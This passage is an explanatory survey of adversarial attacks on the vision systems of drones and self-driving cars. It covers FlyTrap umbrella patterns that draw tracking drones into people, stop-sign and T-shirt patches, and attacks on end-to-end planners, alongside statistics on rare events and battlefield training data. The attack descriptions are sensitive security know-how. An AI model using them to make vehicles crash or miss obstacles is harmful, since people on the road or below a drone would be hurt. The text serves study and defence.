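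The team calculated an ordinary pattern for each of four trackers. They also made a progressive pattern for each by simulating the drone's approach, so that the box would keep shrinking at close range, but they included only two of these in the closed-loop tests. They knew each tracker fully and tested it from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres:

| Tracker | Pattern | Reached 9 m | Reached 6 m | Reached 0.5 m |
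|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer | Progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN-ResNet | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN-ResNet | Progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN-AlexNet | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN-MobileNet | Ordinary | 100% | 86% | 0% |

The last column is the hardest test, because some runs began closer than 9 metres. Its results also fit the geometry, since only the patterns that kept shrinking the box brought the drone within arm's length.

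However, the drone did not fly in these tests. For safety, an operator carried it towards the umbrella until the reported box regained its original size. This shows where a drone would stop, but leaves out momentum, wind and controller delays. The person and place in the tests also came from the videos the team had used to calculate the patterns. Seven successes out of seven are strong evidence that the method works under these conditions, though a true success rate of 65 percent would still produce this result one time in 20.

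### Three commercial drones

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without any knowledge of their software:

| Drone | Starting distance | Reached 9 m | Reached 6 m | Reached 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

A screen recording from the Mini 4 Pro shows its tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flew forwards at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5. In the paper, any approach to within half a metre counts as a crash. In one demonstration, the person struck the HoverAir with the umbrella.

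By the box-size relation, bringing the two lighter drones from 2 metres to half a metre took a larger error than bringing the Mini from 12 metres to 6. The reported height had to fall to a quarter for the lighter drones, but only to a half for the Mini. Xie and colleagues suspect that the lighter drones lack the Mini's checks on tracking and therefore chase the shrunken target at high speed. Starting only 2 metres away probably also left them little room to stop.

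Only the umbrella with the ordinary MixFormer pattern, which looks somewhat like a standing person, worked on the commercial drones. In the tests with full knowledge, that pattern never brought the drone to half a metre. The 100 percent result at half a metre and the commercial crashes therefore come from different umbrellas, and nobody has shown a progressive pattern working on a commercial drone. The sample is also small, and six successes in ten flights are consistent with a true rate of about 26 to 88 percent.

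The pattern seems to matter. A longer version of the paper, *FlyTrap* (2025), reports that a plain black umbrella had no effect on the commercial drones in ten tests, so just covering the person does not explain the result. It also reports that the patterns worked at up to 20 metres, roughly the longest distance at which such drones follow a person, and that a few worked at 30 to 40 metres. In simulation, pointing the umbrella 10 degrees off made little difference, but the attack became much weaker at 30 degrees. The attack also requires the person to notice the drone first.

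Xie and colleagues adapted their patterns to evade consistency checks, and they discuss several other countermeasures without testing them. Two of these, training on attacked images and using methods that guarantee a correct output, mostly deal with wrong class labels, so engineers would have to redesign them for trackers. Altering each image before the tracker processes it works poorly against patterns optimised for many conditions. One published method cleans up images specifically for trackers, but it needs too much computation to run in flight, and a slow tracker loses its target more easily.

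### Stop signs that fool the detector but not the car

In research on cars, by contrast, attacks have often fooled the detector without changing the car's behaviour. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues printed stop signs carrying RP2, SIB and FTE, the three attacks that largely the same team later tried on commercial cars. They filmed the signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. Then they ran a complete driving system in a simulator and deleted detections at random to match the measured rates.

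RP2, the most effective attack, hid the sign in 71 percent of images on average. Yet none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour, because they failed at the distances where the car needed to detect the sign to stop in time. At 30 miles an hour, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One detector still found the SIB sign in 90 percent of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker picked up the sign in time.

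The 71 percent figure also greatly overstates RP2's effect. YOLOv2, the detector RP2 targeted, missed even an unaltered sign an average of 66 percent of the time over the same distances. It never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres.

Wang and colleagues next recalculated the patterns for the stretch of road between the point where a detector first finds the sign and the point where braking becomes too late. They compared the results only at speeds where the car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign:

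| Attack and detector | Images in which the sign was missed, before and after | Speed | Ran the sign, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 25 mph | 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 25 mph | 0% → 40% |
| | | 30 mph | 0% → 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 25 mph | 0% → 10% |
| | | 30 mph | 0% → 80% |
| | | 35 mph | 0% → 100% |

The 10 percent result needed a further change to the pattern. Even so, a roughly 20-point rise in the share of missed images had a much larger effect on the car, because the extra misses came where the car had to decide whether to brake.

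The original FTE pattern's zero success rate also depended on how hard the car braked. In separate tests at 35 miles an hour, the pattern never made the car run the sign when it braked at 6 m/s². When it braked at 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in up to half the runs, depending on the tracker's settings. Gentler braking lengthens the braking distance from 20 metres to 36, where the pattern was far more effective.

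The car failed more often with pedestrians than with stop signs. It hit the pedestrian in 47 percent of runs when they wore an existing T-shirt pattern meant to hide the wearer, and in 82 percent when they wore the revised pattern. The comparison did not include an ordinary T-shirt, so some of these collisions may have happened without the pattern. But at 15 to 20 metres, the original shirt hid its wearer more often than the original stickers hid the sign from the same detectors, which would explain part of the difference between pedestrians and signs.

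The simulation probably underestimates the danger because it treated each image as independent, which produced fewer long gaps in detection than a real sticker would. Shen and colleagues also compared detectors with complete driving systems, using stop signs in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the two sets of results often contradicted each other.

In a more recent study, *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed calculated patches in the CARLA simulator to attack three complete, unmodified open-source driving programs built by other teams. They knew each program's camera network but assumed no access to the rest of its software.

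Patches that made a car stop often worked across the programs, while patches that made it swerve had to be adapted to each one. Two of the programs, NEAT and TCP, predict a series of points to drive through. If those points lead too far from the planned route, a rule based on satellite positioning overrides them and steers the car towards the route. Such a rule can block a false turn, but braking doesn't trigger it because the car stays on its route. The rule also relies on satellite signals, which an attacker can spoof.

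### What an attack success rate measures

Suppose an attack fools a car's software in 5 of 10 images taken half a second apart, a success rate of 50 percent. If the failures alternate with correct detections, a tracker can bridge each gap. If all five are consecutive, the car goes without a detection for more than two seconds. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) therefore measures the longest run of fooled images as well as the success rate, and notes that filtering over time might remove short runs.

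The counting rule can change the figure just as much. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) counts a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them at all. It counts an attack as successful on an image if at least one pedestrian is hidden, because missing even one is dangerous. An attack that independently hides each of five pedestrians with a probability of 20 percent would therefore succeed on 67 percent of images. *PhysPatch* (2025) tested general-purpose models on only the first image of each of 1,000 driving scenes, so its results don't show how an error would develop as the car moves.

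Scores for the whole vehicle can also hide important differences. *AD²* (2026) uses CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score, so a car that hits one and completes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops safely halfway and never moves again.

A pattern with a modest success rate on single images can also have a serious effect. The progressive FlyTrap pattern for SiamRPN-ResNet scored 51 percent on recorded images but reached half a metre in every carried test. The image score averages results over strict and lenient limits on box size, so a pattern that always halved the box could score only about 50 percent. The 71 percent rate in the stop-sign study, however, was almost meaningless. A reader could not have predicted the movement from either figure without also knowing the failure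 rate at each distance and the rate for an unaltered object.

### End-to-end models

The simplest end-to-end designs have no tracker. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested small cars in which a network turns each camera image into a target point on the road and a simple controller steers towards it. The design doesn't compare the target point with earlier ones, although limits on how fast the steering can change still dampen a single error. Projected false lane lines caused large steering errors. The cars drove at only 1 to 2 metres a second, and most of the study's other attacks assumed that the attacker already had access to the software.

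Larger systems often keep some of the stages. The three programs that Wong and colleagues attacked come from a public collection of end-to-end systems, but two of them have a separate controller and a route rule after the network. The label "end-to-end" is therefore a poor guide to which errors a car will tolerate.

*Off the Rails* (2026) attacked newer planners that generate and score many possible paths. These planners have no separate list of objects from which an attacker could delete a car. Changing the camera images directly produced a collision rate of 38.4 percent, while a single patch that had to work in every image produced 13.6 percent. One planner, GTRS-Dense, stayed below 4 percent with the patch but did much worse when the attack could change the whole image, so its low rate with the patch does not show that it resists attacks in general. The tests used NAVSIM, which scores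 planned paths against recorded drives, so they do not show how errors build up over a continuous drive.

End-to-end models can also fail when the images are accurate. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two such models, UniAD and VAD, among simulated cars that drove aggressively, and both models had collisions. In one case, UniAD planned a path that began to turn away from the other car but still hit it.

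An end-to-end network that processes several images together can learn to smooth out brief errors and remember objects. It has no published limit on how long it remembers them, such as a conventional tracker's 60 missed images, so engineers have to measure this by testing it on sequences of faulty images. A drone whose network learned to follow a person by apparent size would still fly too close when that size was wrong. None of these studies attacked an end-to-end flight network, so it is unknown whether one would learn a safer way to judge distance.

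## Why collecting more data does not exhaust the hostile cases

When a network fails on a net or a striped lorry, engineers can collect pictures of the obstacle and retrain the network on them. Repeating this after every failure gradually covers the situations that ordinary traffic produces, although the rarest take a very long time to appear. An opponent can create new situations much faster, and has a strong incentive to choose ones that the training data lacks.

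### The long tail

The long tail consists of the many situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of what a vehicle meets. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, and a car meets each kind on average once every 10 million miles. It will meet some odd event about every 1,000 miles, but after a million miles it will have met fewer than a tenth of the kinds.

Showing that a rare failure really is rare also takes a great deal of driving. If a car fails with probability r in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is

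(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below r, engineers need a clean record so long that a car failing at rate r would have only a 5 percent chance of matching it:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the exact version of this rule to deaths on American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

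This is a minimum, because it assumes the cars cause no deaths. If they did cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. More common events need much less driving. By the same rule, about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

According to Waymo (2026), its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Even if there had been no deaths over that distance, this would only rule out rates above 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo also changed its software many times during that period, so the total combines miles driven by different versions of the system.

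### Estimating the cases nobody has seen

A log of past events contains a clue to how many kinds of event are still missing from it. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If N events include N₁ types that appear exactly once, then

probability that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁ ÷ N

If 120 types of event each appear exactly once in a log of 10,000 events, the probability that the next event is of a type not yet logged is about 1.2 percent. This estimate comes from removing one event at a time and checking whether its type still appears among the other 9,999. The type is missing only if the removed event was its sole example, which is true of 120 of the 10,000 events.

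A fleet that logs 1,000 unusual events a day would therefore meet about 12 events of types new to its log on the next day. Logging more events lowers the probability of meeting a new type, but often slowly. If the second most common type is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth, and so on, a log 100 times as long makes events of new types only about ten times rarer.

The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the events. If they count all nets as one type, new types soon become rare, but if they separate nets by colour, mesh and sag, almost every net is a new type. The estimate is most useful when the categories match differences that affect the vehicle. It does not measure how dangerous the missing types are.

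### When an opponent changes the frequencies

Both calculations hold only if future events come from the same distribution as past ones. Reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini makes this point about the RAND argument in a message that Jones (2025) quotes on a safety mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The argument assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, but an opponent can deliberately change the conditions of use.

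If an unusual obstacle appears once in 10 million miles, the cars met it about 27 times in the 275 million clean miles. Passing it safely each time does not rule out a 10 percent chance of hitting it at each encounter, because cars with that weakness would have a 6 percent chance of the same record. At that frequency, the weakness would cause only one collision in 100 million miles. If someone notices the weakness and makes the obstacle a thousand times as common, the same cars will have a collision every 100,000 miles.

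The Good-Turing estimate fails in the same way. Before 2026 hardly any lorries had zebra stripes, so a log of 10,000 lorries would probably have contained none. Suppose crews then paint stripes on one lorry in 1,000, and the share doubles each week because striped lorries survive more often. After eight weeks, about a quarter of lorries would have stripes. A detector that misses 5 percent of plain lorries and 80 percent of striped ones would then miss 24 percent of all lorries.

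An opponent can also take advantage of conditions that already exist. David Axe reports for the Center for European Policy Analysis that Russian forces began moving armoured vehicles under thick fog in October 2025 because most Ukrainian drones relied on daylight cameras. This choice meant the drones had to detect vehicles in fog far more often.

Ukraine responded by fitting thermal cameras to a significant share of its small drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year. Axe credits the cameras for the drop but does not separate their effect from other causes. Human pilots also flew most of these drones, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly tactics change than of how recognition software performs.

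Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist quoted by Axe, estimated that the cycle of new drones and countermeasures takes between two weeks and three months. Civilian developers usually work more slowly. Waymo was already addressing its cars' collisions with chains and gates when NHTSA opened its inquiry in May 2024, but did not release the update until November.

Mądry and colleagues proposed training for the worst case. With this approach, how often each change occurs does not matter, but engineers still have to anticipate what an opponent might do.

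### Eight factors and 390,625 scenes

Familiar conditions can combine in a great many ways. Suppose engineers describe a scene by eight factors: the type of obstacle, its distance, the viewing angle, the background, the light, the weather, the vehicle's speed and the dirt on the lens. If each factor has five levels, the number of combinations is

5⁸ = 390,625

Eight factors with five levels each give 390,625 possible scenes. A team that staged ten scenes a day would need 107 years to try them all. In simulation, at 30 seconds per scene, 1,000 computers would finish in a little over three hours. But each additional five-level factor multiplies the total by five. Twenty factors give about 95 trillion combinations, which would take the same computers about 90,000 years.

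An opponent can also introduce a factor that was not on the list. Before anyone put tyres on aircraft wings, every test image showed wings without them. If tyre cover becomes a ninth factor with five levels, from none to full, the existing 390,625 scenes all have the level "none" and make up only a fifth of the enlarged set.

Engineers can often use far fewer tests. The eight factors contain 700 possible pairs of levels, such as "fog" with "wire", and each test covers 28 pairs. A few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair and expose any failure that always occurs when two particular conditions coincide. They may miss a failure that needs three conditions, such as a grey strand against pale sky with the sun low. There are 7,000 such triples, and covering them all takes at least 125 tests.

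There are far fewer combinations to test if most failures depend on only two or three factors. That may well be true of accidents, but an opponent looking for gaps in the tests has a reason to combine more factors.

### Fleet data and staged tests

Everything in recordings from vehicles in normal service is real, including the sensors' faults. The recordings cover common hazards thoroughly and reveal some hazards that nobody would have thought to list. An event that occurs once in 10 million miles should have come up about 20 times in Waymo's 200 million miles. That may be enough to reveal a problem, but it is few examples for training.

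Fleet data cannot include a trick that nobody has tried yet, and may omit failures that had no visible effect. Vehicles record far more than people can label, so software has to select clips, for example after hard braking. If a car passes under a sagging wire without detecting it, nothing may trigger the software to save the clip.

Staged tests can fill the gaps that engineers know about. The 3 ÷ r rule works for encounters as well as miles, so 300 encounters without a collision show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of such encounters end in a collision. If an obstacle appears once in 10 million miles, a vehicle would have to travel about 3 billion miles to encounter it 300 times, but a team could stage those encounters on a test track in weeks. The result applies only to obstacles and conditions like those in the test.

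### Simulated and generated scenes

Simulation lets engineers create a rare scene instead of waiting for one. Waymo says its driving software has covered billions of miles in virtual worlds. In February 2026 the company introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar data. The model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large, varied set of videos, so it can depict situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded.

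Engineers can alter a scene with a written prompt, rearrange the road and the traffic, or send the car on a different route from the recorded one. They can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have picked up. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and a car-sized tumbleweed. None involves netting, camouflage, a calculated pattern or a false signal. The model might be able to generate some of these, but an engineer would have to think to ask for them.

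The realism of the generated data is also hard to judge. Waymo calls the simulations hyper-realistic, but its announcement includes no measurements comparing generated and real sensor readings. The lidar data need particular caution because Waymo used further training to turn knowledge from flat video into three-dimensional lidar output, and a video of a net does not record how much laser light its strands reflect. Unless Waymo's cars have scanned similar nets, the model might generate a solid surface where a real lidar would detect only the wall behind the net.

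Conventional simulators, which calculate images from geometry, can also render thin obstacles incorrectly. The 1-millimetre black strand from the earlier example covers about a twentieth of a pixel at 6 metres, so it appears in a real image as a faint line. A simulator that traces one ray of light per pixel would make about one in 20 pixels along the strand completely black and leave the rest unchanged. A network trained on those images would learn to detect scattered black dots, which the real camera would never record. Tracing many rays per pixel corrects the error but takes much more computing.

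Simulation can exaggerate or understate a danger. Lou and colleagues' R-PGA texture hid a car much better in the simulator than on a printed toy, although differences in scale and scenery may explain part of the gap. A simulated wire, by contrast, can be easier to detect than a real one.

Artificial data can still be useful for training, as it was for Dubey and colleagues' wire detector. They drew the wires over real video, and the real background, blur and camera noise probably helped.

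### Automatic search for failures

Engineers can also use software to search for dangerous scenes. A typical program simulates a scene, scores how close the vehicle came to a collision, and then changes the scene to bring the vehicle closer to one. If 40 of the 390,625 scenes cause a failure, a random search would need nearly 10,000 runs on average to find one. A guided search can be much faster if scenes similar to a failure produce near misses, because the program can follow the worsening scores, but it gains little if failures appear abruptly.

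A search that finds nothing does not prove a system safe, as Yao and colleagues' work on drone swarms illustrates. A search can also only test what the simulator can represent. It can vary the thickness of a strand only if the simulator has a setting for it, and it cannot test tyres on a wing unless someone has modelled them. Some of the failures it finds may come from errors in the simulator, so engineers have to repeat the important ones with real sensors.

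### Data from the battlefield

War produces large numbers of real images of things that people were trying to hide, which other sources lack. Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs holds more than 5 million annotated battlefield frames, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, March 2026) cites the defence minister as saying that the training platform provides constantly updated datasets and that Ukraine has millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights.

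There is far more unlabelled video. Zavadska (2026) reports in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* that a dataset open to NATO and Ukrainian users gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage. Five million consecutive frames at 30 a second would last only about 46 hours. The two figures may describe different collections, and annotators would normally choose frames from many flights, but labelling remains a bottleneck.

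Even a large dataset can lose much of its value when the fighting changes. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how the Avengers team began in 2022 with footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, traffic on those roads largely stopped, and models trained on the footage became less useful. The team had to start using drone video, in which vehicles appeared at different angles, sizes and resolutions.

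The team now tests models on a separate set of images that includes repainted, camouflaged and netted vehicles. This set is much harder than ordinary images, but it covers only concealed vehicles that someone has already spotted. The best-hidden vehicles are the least likely to be labeled, because both the software and the human annotators may miss them.

Response time matters as much as dataset size. If an opponent changes methods every T weeks and developers need L weeks to catch up, the developers' model is out of date for roughly L ÷ T of the time. CSIS reports that Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones for detecting aircraft and missiles, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone. Against Bendett's cycle of two weeks to three months, a one-week response would leave a model out of date for half the time at the fastest pace and a thirteenth at the slowest.

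Images may take longer to collect than sounds because, as Todd Humphreys said of the striped lorries, a new paint scheme may require thousands of them. Ukraine also releases the Avengers data on a delay to protect its soldiers, and British companies must use it inside a secure system without downloading it. These precautions are sensible, but they mean outside developers train on somewhat older tactics.

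### Why the problem may be smaller than it looks

Many hostile scenes look different but cause failures for the same physical reasons. Nets, wires and chains are all thin. Stripes, swirls and spots all change a lorry's surface but leave most of its shape, movement and engine heat unchanged. A fix for the underlying cause can therefore work on variants nobody has recorded. Thermal cameras, for example, help drones find vehicles in fog and under many kinds of paint. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* also cites analysts who argue that developers can retrain models quickly once a new pattern appears.

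Results from Ukraine give the optimists some support. CSIS reports that the range of automatic target recognition in combat rose from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre, even though both sides used decoys and camouflage. The study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting progress, and better cameras may explain part of the gain. CSIS also reports that engineers must keep retraining their models to maintain accuracy.

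Broad pretraining, in which a network learns from a large and varied collection of images before specialising, may also help with new disguises. In Lou and colleagues' toy-car test, the two larger general-purpose models resisted the texture fairly well. However, the team had designed the texture against YOLOv3, so the test does not show how well the larger models would resist one designed against them.

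Evidence from military developers is mixed. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russian firms with both civilian and military customers have larger and more varied datasets, and that their AI matures faster than systems from closed military programmes. Those firms also have more chances to test, so data may not be the only reason. In Ukraine, the Avengers team found that small specialised models were much more accurate on drone footage than one comprehensive model. The two findings are compatible, because engineers can train a small model on a broad collection of data and then specialise it for one task.

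A vehicle can avoid an obstacle without recognising it. Its software can mark which parts of the surrounding space are occupied and steer around them, whether they contain a lorry or an elephant. The software then doesn't need a class for every solid object, which removes a large part of the long tail of rare cases. But the sensors still have to detect the obstacle, and a net whose strands return too little light will remain marked as free space. A false laser echo can also make empty space appear occupied.

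Treating every unidentified object as an obstacle also makes a car stop needlessly. If it meets a harmless one, such as a drifting plastic bag, every 20 miles and a dangerous one every 20,000 miles, it will make 1,000 needless stops for each useful one. The car therefore still has to recognise what it can safely ignore, and an opponent may try to make an obstacle resemble those things. This approach helps a drone looking for a particular vehicle even less, because detecting that something occupies a space does not distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one.

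## How road driving and drone flight differ

The difficulty of preparing for a hostile scene depends partly on the vehicle. A car's cameras view most objects from the side and nearly level, while a drone may approach the same object from any height. The drone also has lighter sensors, no lanes to follow, more empty space around it, and usually nobody on board. The table compares a car on public roads with a small four-rotor drone.

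| Factor | Car | Small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Along a surface, by steering and changing speed | In three dimensions, by tilting and changing thrust |
| Viewpoint | Mostly from the side, nearly level | From the side, above or below, often tilted |
| Maps and rules | Lanes, signs, rights of way and often a detailed map | Height limits and no-fly zones, with few visible markings |
| Overhead obstacles | Only those lower than the roof | Wires, branches and nets at any height |
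| Sensors and computing | Room for several kinds of sensor and a powerful computer | Every extra gram costs flight time |
| Delay | Matters most at motorway speed or close range | Matters in most fast manoeuvres |
| Stopping | Can stand still without using power | Has to keep hovering or find somewhere to land |
| Recorded experience | Nearly 200 million driverless miles at Waymo alone | Spread over many small projects and military collections |
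| Opponent | Rare on most journeys | Rare in civilian flight, common at the front in a war |

### Counting the viewpoints

The range of directions from which a camera can view an object is a solid angle, measured in steradians. A complete sphere around the object covers 4π steradians, or about 12.6. The directions between the horizon and an elevation α cover

solid angle = 2π × sin α

A car's cameras view most vehicles and people from no more than 10 degrees above the horizon, a range of directions that covers about 1.1 steradians. A drone may view the same object from anywhere in the upper hemisphere, which covers about 6.3 steradians, nearly six times as much.

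The 10-degree limit is only a rule of thumb. A camera 2 metres above the road looks down at an angle steeper than 10 degrees at any spot on the surface within about 11 metres. A drone's range of viewing angles can also extend beyond the upper hemisphere, because it may fly beneath a branch or a bridge.

The aircraft's tilt multiplies the number of views. Suppose engineers divide the viewing directions into patches of equal area, each the size of one that spans 10 degrees of compass bearing and the lowest 10 degrees of elevation. The car's range contains 36 patches and the drone's about 207. If the drone banks by up to 45 degrees either way and the engineers want an example for every 10 degrees of bank, they need nine versions of each patch. That makes nearly 1,900 views, compared with 36 for a car that stays level.

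Software can imitate the view from a banking drone by rotating an existing picture, so engineers do not have to photograph every angle. Bahnam and colleagues trained their racing drone's gate detector on randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled images, and used seven artificial images for every real one. But rotating a photograph taken from the side cannot reveal a lorry's roof, so engineers still need pictures from each elevation or accurate models.

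The wider range of views is a problem for attackers too. A pattern on a vehicle's roof may have to fool a drone from many heights and angles. The printed patches that Shrestha and colleagues designed for overhead views stopped working when viewed from the side.

### Tilt, weight and delay

A car under hard braking dips its nose by a few degrees at most. A four-rotor drone has no brakes and slows down by leaning back, so that part of its thrust points against its direction of travel. To hold its height while accelerating or braking at a, it has to tilt by an angle θ for which

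tan θ = a ÷ g

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². The drone in the earlier stopping example braked at 10 m/s², which takes a tilt of about 46 degrees. If the example camera's image is 480 pixels tall, it covers 37 degrees above and below its centre. A camera that points level in a hover would therefore lose sight of an obstacle straight ahead just as the drone braked to avoid it.

Designers can add a second camera, use a wider lens or mount the camera on a stabiliser. Racing teams angle the camera upwards so that it faces forwards when the drone tilts in fast flight. Bahnam and colleagues trained their controllers for camera angles between 43 and 50 degrees. When the drone hovers, the camera points well above the horizon, which is acceptable in a race but awkward for a drone that must inspect its surroundings slowly.

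Extra sensors would help, but they are heavy for a drone. With the same rotors, the power needed to hover grows roughly as mass^1.5. Adding 200 grams to the team's 966-gram drone would raise its mass by 21 percent and its hovering power by about 33 percent. The same 200 grams would add 0.01 percent to the mass of a 2-tonne car.

Computing also limits a drone's sensors and range. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, from around early 2026, reports that more capable software needs more computing power, which adds weight and uses more electricity. Some tasks need very little computing power, though. The network that controlled the Delft racing drone's motors had three layers of 64 units and ran on a small flight processor. The much larger network that found the gates needed a separate computer.

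A drone's software can react faster than a person, though this helps only if it has detected the obstacle. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, compared their racing drone, Swift, with expert pilots. The delay between sensing and action was 40 milliseconds for Swift and an average of 220 milliseconds for the pilots. At 22 metres a second, roughly Swift's top speed, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220.

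### Rules, stopping and experience

Traffic rules make a car's surroundings more predictable than a drone's. Lanes limit where other vehicles are likely to go, and a detailed map lets the software check what it detects against what should be there. Height limits and no-fly zones restrict where a drone may fly, but they do little to make other aircraft predictable. However, an attacker can try to mislead a car by forging signs and lane markings, which would not affect a drone that does not use them.

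A car can often slow down and stop when its software is unsure. This isn't always safe, because a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision, but a stopped car needs no further power or measurement to stay where it is. A hovering drone needs both, so it drifts if its position estimate drifts, and its battery limits how long it can wait. Cutting the motors is worse, because a drone falling from 20 metres would hit the ground after two seconds at about 70 km/h. Landing is the nearest equivalent to parking, but there may be a road, a river or a crowd below.

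Cars also have far more recorded experience. Swift flew 483 timed laps of a 75-metre course during a week of practice and races, or about 36 kilometres. Waymo's cars have driven roughly nine million times that distance without a driver. A research project does not need a commercial fleet's mileage, and drones can gain much of their experience in simulation. Guido de Croon, one of the Delft team, told Live Science in *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that training the controller took something like millions of tries.

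Those attempts taught the drone to fly but did not train its vision. The simulator modelled only physics and gave the controller an estimate of the drone's position and motion, while a separate network processed the camera images. The drone can therefore fly for any length of time in this kind of simulation without encountering a net or a painted lorry.

### The case for flight being easier

Flight is arguably the easier problem. Above the trees and buildings, a drone has few obstacles to avoid and a long view. At 15 metres a second with 200 metres of clear view, it has 13 seconds before it reaches an obstacle at the limit of that view. A car at 50 km/h on a bend with 40 metres of view has less than 3 seconds. The drone can also climb or move sideways, while the car may have a wall on one side and oncoming traffic on the other.

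The argument is weaker near the ground, where most drones take off, land and operate. Long sight lines are also little help with wires, which may be too thin to detect until the drone is almost touching them.

Losing a drone also matters less than losing a car. A racing team or an army may accept frequent crashes if the drone is cheap and nobody is on board. The most reliable controller that the Delft team used in its 2025 competition completed 88.4 percent of 43 flights, and the team blamed most of the failures on hardware or on work still in development. That completion rate is respectable for a racing drone but far too low for a taxi service. A drone without passengers can still injure people on the ground.

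Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that ground vehicles face the harder terrain. Mud, ditches and rubble can stop a ground robot, and its software has to distinguish obstacles it can push through, such as tall grass, from solid ones, such as a post. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had largely not yet applied autonomous navigation to ground vehicles, and it expected the technical obstacles to be more complex there than in the air. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces carried out their first attack using only uncrewed vehicles, near the village of Lyptsi, but people steered them remotely.

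Clark's point is strongest for vehicles that leave the road. People build and maintain paved streets for driving, so a robotaxi avoids much of the difficulty that a military ground robot faces. City driving is hard mainly because many people and vehicles are close by.

### Racing against human champions

Drone racing is a fairly strict test of fast flight. Human pilots wear headsets that show live video from the drone's camera, and both human-piloted and autonomous drones must pass through a series of gates in the right order.

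Swift was the first autonomous drone to beat human champions using only its own sensors and computer. The course had seven square gates in a space 30 metres long, 30 wide and 8 high, and each race lasted three laps. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions, who had practised on the course for a week. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time.

The race score alone does not prove that Swift was the better competitor, because two equally good opponents would produce a score at least that favourable to Swift about 21 percent of the time. Of Swift's ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two Swift was simply slower.

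The 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi was harder in one respect, because independent organisers designed the course and did not let teams measure it precisely. The course had 11 gates, each with a 1.5-metre-wide opening, and a race lasted two laps. The Delft drone recorded the fastest time, 16.56 seconds. The official results of its three knockout wins over human champions list no finishing time for any of the pilots, and none for the drone in the final. The tournament therefore tested the ability to avoid crashing as well as speed.

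Other teams did much worse. The organisers supplied the drones, so the software accounts for most of the difference between entrants. Two other autonomous drones failed to finish in the quarter-finals, and the humans who beat them took 23 and 24 seconds. Those pilots may have been flying cautiously, since Kaufmann and colleagues observed that human pilots slow down once they have a clear lead. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* reports a top speed of 43 km/h for another team in the main time trial, where the Delft drone reached about 100 km/h.

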